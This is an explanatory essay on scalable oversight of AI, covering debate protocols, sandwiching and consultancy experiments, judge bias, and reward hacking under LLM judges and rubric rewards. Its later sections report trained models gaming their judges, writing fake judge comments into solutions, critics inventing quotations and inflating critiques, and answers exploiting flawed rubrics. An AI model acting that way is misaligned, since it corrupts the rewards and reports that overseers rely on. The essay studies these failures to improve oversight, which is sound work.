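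Splitting a review into small checks doesn't always help. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organizer tests a schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If one of 20 requirements is broken, a random pick misses it 95% of the time. Even if the organizer made no mistakes, they would need 59 passed checks to reach a score of 20, so they would do better to read the whole list.

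Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose an error anywhere in the answer. One such check quickly tests the product of two matrices. Using assumed figures for mental effort, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five of these tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who spends the same effort multiplying the matrices once.

### The brother's silence as a debate

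The assistant replied that the brother is pulling away because he resents having been the child the family sent away. Suppose the user had also written that the brother said, "You got to stay," at the funeral. Alice defends the reply, and Bob can attack it at four points. These attacks end very differently.

1. **He stopped calling after the funeral.** Alice quotes the user's message and the judge reads the line. That settles what the user wrote.
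2. **The family sent only him.** Bob asks where the user said this. The user never mentioned what happened to any other children, so Alice can't produce a line and loses.
3. **He resents it.** Alice quotes "You got to stay." Bob agrees that the user reported these words but thinks they could express grief, or just state a fact. Alice replies that people rarely bring up something so old unless it still hurts. Bob says that funerals are exactly when they do. After any number of such exchanges, the judge still has to answer the question "does this show resentment?"
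4. **The resentment is why he stopped calling.** This branch ends in whether he would have called if he had not felt it. Nothing in the transcript bears on that directly.

The second branch shows a strength of debate. Training would teach Alice to stop writing "the child the family sent away" and to claim only what the user's message supports. But Bob would then have to attack the motive, and the judge can only form an opinion about that.

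The assumption that fails is that the judge evaluates the final statement correctly. Suppose H(z) is the judge's answer to a final statement z, and T(z) is whether z is true. In the prime-counting debate, H(z) = T(z), because anyone can check whether 15 is prime. For "this shows resentment", we have no reason to think that H(z) = T(z), and if the brother's feelings are indeterminate, T(z) may not have a value.

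PSPACE debate with perfect play still finds the answer that follows from H. That answer is true if H matches the truth. When H is an opinion, debate guarantees only that the verdict follows from the judge's own opinions about the final statements.

Suppose 70% of raters would say that the remark shows resentment. Under the 2023 protocol, Alice predicts 70%, Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins. She would win even if the brother felt no resentment. Asking more raters would give a better estimate of the 70%, but no further evidence about whether the brother felt resentment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem what happens when human judgments are wrong on some questions.

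The other two proposals have the same problem. In amplification, the helpers can find every mention of the aunt, but the person decides what the mentions show together, and the model learns to decide as that person would. In recursive reward modeling, an assistant can list the evidence for and against resentment, but the user still has to rate the conclusion.

The protocol from Zhang and colleagues fails more safely than debate, which ends with a winner even when the last question has no checkable answer. In the protocol, a passed check raises the score only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it. If the assistant is asked which of the user's words suggest that the brother is resentful, a capable model will find some whether or not he is. So q and q̄ are both 1, and each pass multiplies the score by 1. The score never reaches 20, and the review ends in a rejection.

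One fix, which Irving and colleagues favor, is for judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Bob could argue that the message doesn't settle the brother's motive, and offer another motive that fits each line Alice quotes equally well. That is probably the best outcome a debate about the brother can have. The judge still has to decide whether the rival motives fit equally well, but this seems easier than deciding which one is true. The risk is that Bob can say something similar about almost any question. Irving and colleagues note that we could tell if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but we might miss cases where a debater should have admitted it and didn't.

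Even when a branch can be checked and the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater is free to choose which true statements to make, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant each report slightly with almost no effect on the chance of winning, and the information these reports convey about some other matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a debate about whether the user mentioned any other children, Alice could quote only lines in which the brother sounds bitter. The judge would get the right answer about the children and might also form an untested view of the brother's motive.

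### Clues that repeat each other

So far the debate has been about a single remark, but people usually infer motives from several clues. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to combine clues that are correlated. Their main concern is judging whether a new AI system is safe. Ten research papers may each suggest that it is, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave and that theory is wrong, all ten fail as evidence. Debate usually treats a conclusion as a deduction, which holds if every step holds, whereas clues only make a conclusion more or less likely, by an amount that depends on how the clues are related.

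Suppose that before hearing any clues we put the odds that the brother acts out of resentment at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The user then offers five clues: the brother left the funeral early, never mentions the aunt, forgot two birthdays, sold the watch their mother left him, and made the remark about staying. Say each clue is three times as likely if he is resentful as if he isn't, which gives it a likelihood ratio of three.

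If the clues are independent once we fix whether he is resentful, we multiply the odds by three for each:

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/4

That is about 61 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

Now suppose the user wasn't at the funeral and heard all five from one cousin, who thinks the brother is bitter and picks or colors his stories to match. If the first story already tells us everything the cousin's opinion is worth, the other four add nothing:

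1/4 × 3 = 3/4

The probability is then 43%. The same five clues make resentment almost certain in the first case and less likely than not in the second. If the clues came from two independent sources, each multiplying the odds by three, the probability would be 69%.

A debate that takes the clues one at a time could easily miss this. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces combine by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Independent clues can be combined by adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios. If Alice inflates one clue's ratio from three to ten, Bob can challenge that clue. With the cousin's stories, however, each clue would be worth a factor of three if it were the only one. Bob could examine all five and find nothing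 wrong, because the mistake is in multiplying them.

The likelihood ratio is also hard to justify. To measure it, someone would have to find brothers whose motives were known and count how many of the resentful ones left a funeral early. Without that count, the figure of three is another opinion.

### Could the debaters argue about the overlap?

In cases like this, the rules of debate let Bob point out that all five clues came from the cousin. If the user wrote "my cousin told me all this," Bob can quote the line, and the judge can see that Alice has counted one source five times. Debate may even be good at such cases, since Bob has a strong incentive to search a long conversation for a shared source that a tired judge would overlook.

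It works less well when the overlap leaves no trace. Suppose the user did see everything at the funeral in person, but had believed for years that the brother was resentful. That belief might have affected what the user noticed and remembered. Bob can suggest this, and Alice can answer that the user also noticed things that don't fit, such as the brother crying. The debate then comes down to how much the belief affected the memories, which the judge can't check any more than the motive itself. Depending on the judge's guess, the probability could be anywhere from 43% to 98%.

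There may also be too many possible overlaps to argue about. Five clues form ten pairs, and 50 clues form 1,225. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of findings can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, so checking pairs isn't always enough. An honest Bob might suspect that Alice's total is too high but be unable to say which clues overlap, much like a debater facing an obfuscated argument.

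Bob may also fail to suspect anything. Developers often plan to use two copies of one model as the debaters, to keep them evenly matched. If the model learned from its training data to read early departures from funerals and forgotten birthdays as separate signs of resentment, both copies will probably make that mistake, and neither will gain by pointing it out. Using a different model as Bob would help somewhat, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

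Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing new protocols for correlated evidence. When a user asks about their brother, a simpler step is to have the debaters establish where each clue came from before they argue about what it means. The conversation often records who saw or said what, so the judge can read it to check where the clues came from.

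## Experiments in which the answer is hidden from the judge

The theory of debate assumes that the judge gets the last disputed statement right. Researchers run experiments to find out how well real judges do, and nearly all of these experiments have the same design. The researchers pick questions whose answers they know and keep those answers from the judge. The judge gets some kind of help, such as a debate between two AI systems, and then chooses an answer. The method's score is how often the judge chooses correctly.

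### Sandwiching

The general form of this design is called sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between the abilities of two groups of people. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test. The less able group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook, and doctors then assess how well they did. The laypeople stand in for anyone who has to supervise a system that knows more than they do.

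Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which has exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes to answer the QuALITY questions. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
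|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

The study was small. Each figure for people is an average over four participants, after the researchers excluded one person per group who did far better than the rest without help.

People may have simply copied the model whenever they didn't know the answer, rather than cross-examining it and catching its mistakes. Suppose someone knows 40% of the exam answers and guesses the rest from four options. They score 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. If they instead copy the model on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 66% of those, they score about 80% without checking anything.

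Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. Copying the model works only while people know things the model doesn't, so this way of beating the model will stop working as models improve.

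### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The QuALITY stories became the standard material for debate experiments, and the first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to read a story and argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, with supporting quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story, the quotations and both arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve their accuracy further. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a round of counterarguments did not help either.

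Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judge. The debaters were people, most of them from a university debate team. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time. They were right 74% of the time in the comparison condition, consultancy, where the judge heard from a single expert who had been told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But when the researchers used the language model GPT-4 as debater and consultant, debate was no better than consultancy.

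In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters, and human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time. They also found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants, and so were right less often.

A story is a special case, because the judge could answer the question by reading it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tried nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. That is a low bar, as they acknowledge, since a consultant who is wrong half the time can do real damage. It is more informative to compare debate with a judge who gets no help:

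- On tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate beat the unaided judge. It did not beat a judge who simply read the article.
- On most tasks where the judge could see everything but was a weaker reasoner, debate had little or no advantage.

This explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A debater can make up for a missing text by quoting the right line, but a judge who can't follow the algebra may not be able to follow an argument about it either. Parrish's judges could skim the story, so they had less to gain from debate than Michael's. Debaters also have to be able to find the right line, which may be why GPT-4 did no better in debate than in consultancy.

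Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an assistant. With a single AI consultant, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. When a second AI argued the other side, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Judges who already have an opinion

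Most people have no views about a science fiction story they haven't read, but someone asking about their own brother has probably had a theory for years. In the closest experiment to that situation, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against the scientific literature.

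The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true and how sure they were, went through three rounds with either two opposing AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite reference sources. Each method had 448 sessions.

| | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
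|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate therefore ended 10 points ahead of consultancy. The abstract of the conference version, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and about 5 for skeptical ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, so the difference comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges more accurate. When judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges ended up right in 40% of sessions, compared with 61% for skeptical judges. Perhaps people who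 trust official science also trust a well-referenced AI. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance, because Rahman and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the method's effect depended on the judge's beliefs.

So debate helped people whose general outlook might have misled them, which is encouraging for questions about families. But both groups were right more than 59% of the time before any help, so their outlooks can't have misled them very badly on these claims. A harder test would use judges whose prior opinions are wrong on most of the questions.

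Rahman and colleagues also used a language model as the judge. It scored 69.8% after a debate, about the same as people. When the researchers gave it personas matching the participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and let the debaters see those personas, it scored 78.5%. This is odd, since a persona adds opinions but no knowledge of the claims, and the experiment is worth repeating.

### When the first opinion comes from the AI

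An overseer usually reads the assistant's answer before checking it, and may start to believe it. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and arranged for it to be right on three questions in four. They chose questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban so that few participants would know the answers.

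In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the model. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Half of them had also read arguments by the model for both possible answers before the conversation. Reading the arguments did not improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That finding came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs to be replicated, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges.

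The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Each of 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their confidence in the AI's answers rose after this research even when the answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right. This happened even in a group who earned $15 extra for each correct answer.

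Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what a person already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a participant who confirms three of them may become more confident in the conclusion. This is plausible, but the web pages themselves may also have been misleading, and could have led anyone to the wrong answer whether or not they had seen the AI's.

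A comparison group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 73% and 74% for the two main groups. Two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answer, and two others did worse than nearly all of them. The similar averages could mean that the AI's answer made little difference, or that it helped when it was right and did about as much harm when it was wrong, but ten people are too few to tell.

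The problem can arise even if the overseer hasn't read the answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone who evaluates a powerful model can often guess what it would claim, and may lean toward that claim from the start. In the example of the brother, both the assistant's opinion and the user's could sway the overseer. The overseer could at least write down what the user's message seems to support before reading the assistant's reply, but this wouldn't remove the influence of the user's opinion, which shapes the message.

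### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why debate sometimes fails. In its version of debate, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides for itself whether the solution is right and gives its reasons. A weaker model then judges the solution. The paper's version of consultancy leaves out the critic, but the first model still defends its own solution. This makes the comparison with debate fairer than it would be with a consultant who has to lie half the time.

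They scored the judge separately on recognizing right solutions and on recognizing wrong ones, and averaged the two scores. A judge who approves everything does badly on this measure, even if most solutions are right. They tried five pairs of models. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no real difference in the other two. (One of the three gains fell to 7 points when they simplified the judge's instructions.)

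In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, so the judge had nothing to gain from its critiques. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone was not enough for success.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the study, Elasky and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a tree (a branching diagram) with n nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The solution rejected a total only if it was smaller than n. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no errors and accepted the solution. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. A tree with three nodes therefore needs a total of at least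 5, but the solution would not reject a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

Another critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which did not exist in the code, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. In that pair of models, judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking in 67–82% of cases under consultancy. With a critic present, that fell to 16–31%, and judges summarized the critic's argument instead of testing it.

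Longer debates made almost no difference. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether it saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's first message. Later rounds may still matter in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra turn helped when the judge was weak.

These conclusions rest on five pairs, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable, so the critic's advantage is hard to separate from general ability. Earlier in 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to accept a plausible argument when both debaters were wrong.

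The three successful pairs also call for caution. In each, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's ability. That is good if the critic is honest. The critic in this experiment was free to agree or disagree and had no reason to mislead the judge. A critic rewarded for winning might try to, and then it would matter a great deal how well the judge checks its claims.

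### Measuring whether a method favors the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that counting correct verdicts can also mislead. In their extreme example, the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they used chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent while providing no oversight.

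They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it. Let p₂ be the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₂

The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, which gives honesty a slight advantage. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1 and scores zero. A judge who ignores the AI and gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 scores log 0.7 − log 0.3, or about 0.85. On this measure, a judge can therefore do worse with a persuasive AI than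 with no help.

In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, debate had the highest score difference, and consultancy did worse than having the judge work alone. The result depends on models that argued for a wrong answer because a researcher told them to, and a model that deceives without being told to might be better at it.

Part of the measure works without an answer key, which makes it useful for thinking about the brother. An overseer could have an AI argue that he is resentful, then start again and have it argue that he is grieving. If the judge ends up at 0.8 for whichever motive the AI defended, the judge is following the advocate, and the overseer can see that the method is useless here without knowing the true motive. If the judge ends up at 0.8 for resentment and 0.6 for grief, the method favors resentment by 0.29. Whether that counts for or against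 the method depends on what the brother feels, so without a key the overseer can find the size of the difference but not its sign.

### From a hidden answer to no answer

The researchers could look up the answer to every question in these experiments, so each success shows that a method works where they could have used an answer key instead. This is unavoidable, because counting correct verdicts requires knowing which verdicts are correct. To draw conclusions about an AI's motives, we have to infer from questions whose answers were hidden from the judge to questions whose answers nobody knows. The more similar the two kinds of question are, the stronger that inference is.

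Quotations are the best reason for optimism. Michael's judges could rely on the quoted passages because software had confirmed them, and software can check a quotation from the user's message just as easily. Some of the story questions also involve reading a person's character from small signs, as the assistant did with the brother. One of Parrish's questions is what shows that a retired space pilot called Si is humble. The right answer is that he doesn't realize he would count as a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and the wrong one is how he behaves when he receives a gold watch.

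But the answer to such a question depends on what careful readers think. In the set that Michael and colleagues used, everyone who read the story without a time limit had chosen the official answer, so a judge who does well usually agrees with careful readers. Their agreement is almost enough to settle a question about Si, because he exists only in the story. The brother, however, exists outside the user's message, so every careful reader of that message could agree that he is resentful and be wrong.

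The brother's case also differs from the story debates, where the debaters had a long text that the judge had never seen. Here the judge can read the user's message in a minute, and the debaters know nothing else about the brother. This is more like the tasks where Kenton's judges could see everything and debate helped little. If the user had written hundreds of messages over several months, debaters could find lines that a judge would miss, and the inference from the story debates would be stronger. Even then, they would only be helping the judge with what the user wrote.

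Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps when a critic turns a hard judgment into a small claim that the judge can check. They hope this will extend to tasks such as judging research proposals, where a critic might find a hidden assumption, but say their experiments do not show that it will. An objection about the brother's motive usually leads only to another matter of opinion. Elasky and colleagues also advise anyone planning to use debate on a new kind of task to test first, on a sample with known answers, whether the critic is better than the judge, but no such sample exists for motives.

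Limited evidence suggests that AI help gets worse as questions become more interpretive, even when they still have an answer key. Bowman's participants reported that the assistant was less useful for questions such as what a story's message was, where it tended to make things up or rely on weak hints in the text. They handled factual questions by asking it for a quotation they could look up.

Researchers could test this with a series of questions that have known answers but get closer and closer to the brother's case. They might start with arithmetic, go on to facts in a story and then a character's motives, and finish with real people whose private letters came to light later. If debate's advantage over an unaided judge held up along the whole series, it would be more reasonable to expect some advantage with the brother too. If the advantage shrank at each step, we should expect little.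 Even a good result would not fully cover the brother's case, because people can only write about the motives they recognize in themselves, and the brother may not know why he stopped calling.

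## Training experiments in which a judge's score is the reward

A judge that does well in an experiment can still fail as a source of training rewards, because training makes every kind of high-scoring answer more common, including the kinds the judge wrongly accepts.

Suppose a judge rejects 980 of 1,000 wrong answers. The 20 it accepts all begin "It is well known that", and this judge accepts anything that begins that way. Training rewards those 20 answers, so the model uses the phrase more often. Once every answer begins with it, the same judge accepts every wrong answer. Its 98% success rate applied only to the mix of answers the model wrote before training.

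Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a judge's test results can be a poor guide to how well it works when its score is the reward. They trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which they used as their standard. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a score and others scored immediately. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds matched the standard to a fairly similar degree. The researchers then trained models using each judge's score as the reward. With the judges that didn't reason, the reward kept rising while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the models began to fall. With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose very high, but for a worrying reason.

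### DeepMind's debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, tests whether a debate opponent can protect the judge from reward hacking. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward.) The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. Alone, the judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems, which resembled those in a hard American school competition. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

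The researchers had the answers to the problems but kept them out of debate training and used them only to measure accuracy. Each round of training went as follows:

1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, who is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favor. If she wins six of the eight, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets the remaining 0.25.
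4. Training updates the model on both roles.

For comparison, the researchers trained a model without Bob. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Alice had learned to write the verdict into her solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

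In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The task is to count the possible orders of the afternoon's typing, given that letter 8 was typed before lunch. Alice reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 either remains in the pile or doesn't, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. But she assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary may already have typed it, or the boss may deliver it partway through the afternoon, and including those cases gives 704. Alice's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge called her reasoning sound.

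Tricks like this carry over easily to new problems. Models trained on the judge's score earned almost as much reward on new problems as on the ones they had practiced, while a model trained on the answer key showed a much larger drop. The researchers' explanation is that mathematical skill is specific to the question, whereas a judge's weaknesses are much the same for every question.

Debate prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and accuracy reached a higher peak:

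| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The model trained on the answer key scored 77.3, which is 4.7 points higher than the 72.6 reached with the judge alone. Debate reached 74.7, a gain of 2.1 points, so the researchers say that it recovered 45% of the gap. This share is less certain than it sounds, because they trained only one model on the answer key. If a second run on the key had peaked one point higher, the share would be 37%.

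The two-point gain is also small. Debate's effect after the peak matters more, because it kept accuracy close to its highest level while the model without a critic kept getting worse. The critic had to learn alongside Alice for this to work, since a fixed critic did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better sped up the reward hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness.

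### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob's instructions in the main prompt were to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. This is unsurprising, since he gained whatever reward Alice lost, so conceding reduced his own.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, and according to the team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore capped his critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized him for going over. All three caps kept training stable, though at 150 words Bob still used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. The researchers think that without a restriction like this, debate training will by default produce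 a critic that exploits the judge.

A 150-word cap also limits honest criticism, because some errors take longer to explain, particularly to a judge weaker than the critic. In the brother's case, Bob might need to show that five separate clues all came from one cousin, and quoting the five passages could use up most of his 150 words.

The team argues that Bob's honesty doesn't matter much, because developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. His job is to attack that answer as hard as he can, just as a defense attorney argues for a client who may be guilty. This makes sense in mathematics, where Alice can defend a correct answer by showing her work. It is less convincing when the question is the brother's motive, because Bob can attack a true explanation about as easily as a false one. Alice might learn to claim less, which would be good, or she might learn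 which motives this judge is most reluctant to doubt.

Bob behaved worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited the judge to fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge tended to believe him. Software could check whether a quotation was real, but not whether Bob had interpreted it fairly.

The DeepMind paper also discusses a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker LLM judge and got a more mixed result. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and this reward hacking grew worse during training. Solutions can improve while the judging deteriorates because training only compares attempts with one another. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong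 ones. Correct solutions then receive an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favors correct solutions, even though the judge's verdicts are nearly useless to anyone who reads them.

The DeepMind researchers suggest that the problems in Wells and colleagues' study were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, which the DeepMind researchers think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The easy problems could explain some of the difference in results, but the studies also used different models and rules. The conclusion that critics exploit judges is safer because both studies found it.

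### Turning a rubric into a reward

Mathematics has an answer key to measure all this against. Where there is no key, developers usually rely on rubric rewards. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the subject, trace rubrics to educational testing, where they turn a teacher's general sense of quality into criteria that another teacher could apply. In AI training, the judge's yes-or-no marks on the weighted criteria combine into a single reward:

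R = (weights of desirable properties present + weights of undesirable properties absent) / (sum of all weights)

where every weight counts as positive in the sums. R therefore runs from 0 to 1.

Here is a made-up rubric for the user's message about their brother, applied to two replies. Both replies offer condolences. The confident reply then says the brother stopped calling because he resented having been sent to the aunt's. The cautious reply mentions the time at the aunt's but says the message doesn't show why he stopped calling.

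| Criterion | Weight | Confident reply | Cautious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the mother's death | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refers to the time at the aunt's | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a clear reason for the silence | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| States a guess as fact | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

The rubric rewards naming a motive more than it penalizes inventing one, so training would teach the assistant to name a motive, even though each of the four criteria seems reasonable and a judge could apply them all correctly.

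Language models write rubrics with this flaw too. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, collected 169 tasks with questions that call for a firm conclusion the supplied documents can't support. They had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Another model then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. In 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the rubric, that answer was unsupported but scored at least as high as an honest one.

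One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, so nobody could derive a number from them. The rubric still gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of benefit. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues did not train a model on these rubrics, so the figures show what training could exploit, but not whether it would. Their method of checking is still useful for the question about the brother's motive. Each task comes with a certificate that lists which claims the documents support and which they don't. Someone could write a certificate for the user's message without knowing the brother's motive, because it would only have to state that the message doesn't establish one. A reward based on that certificate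 would teach the assistant to claim only what the evidence supports, but not to find the motive.

### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

A rubric reward can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, separates these two problems. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong grader supplying the reward. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly earned credits on rubric criteria were rejected by all three panel members.

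| Grader used in training | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the panel's standards, most of the model's apparent gains by the end of training with the weak grader were not real. The grader's most common mistake was to accept a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion. If a criterion required a reply to acknowledge the mother's death and ask how the user is coping, it might give full credit for condolences alone. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one seventh as many.

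A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. The panel's three judges compared the original model's answers with those of the same model after it was trained on medicine using the strong grader. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

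The content of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. It is easy to list what a good reply about the brother might mention, such as the funeral, the aunt and the possibility of grief, but impossible to list everything it might wrongly assert. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers point out that this is a correlation, and judges without a rubric might prefer short answers, though that preference wouldn't explain the extra incorrect claims.

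### Changing the rubric during training

One remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured the problem, using GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded only every 20 steps because it costs 20 times as much. On medical questions, the two scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%.

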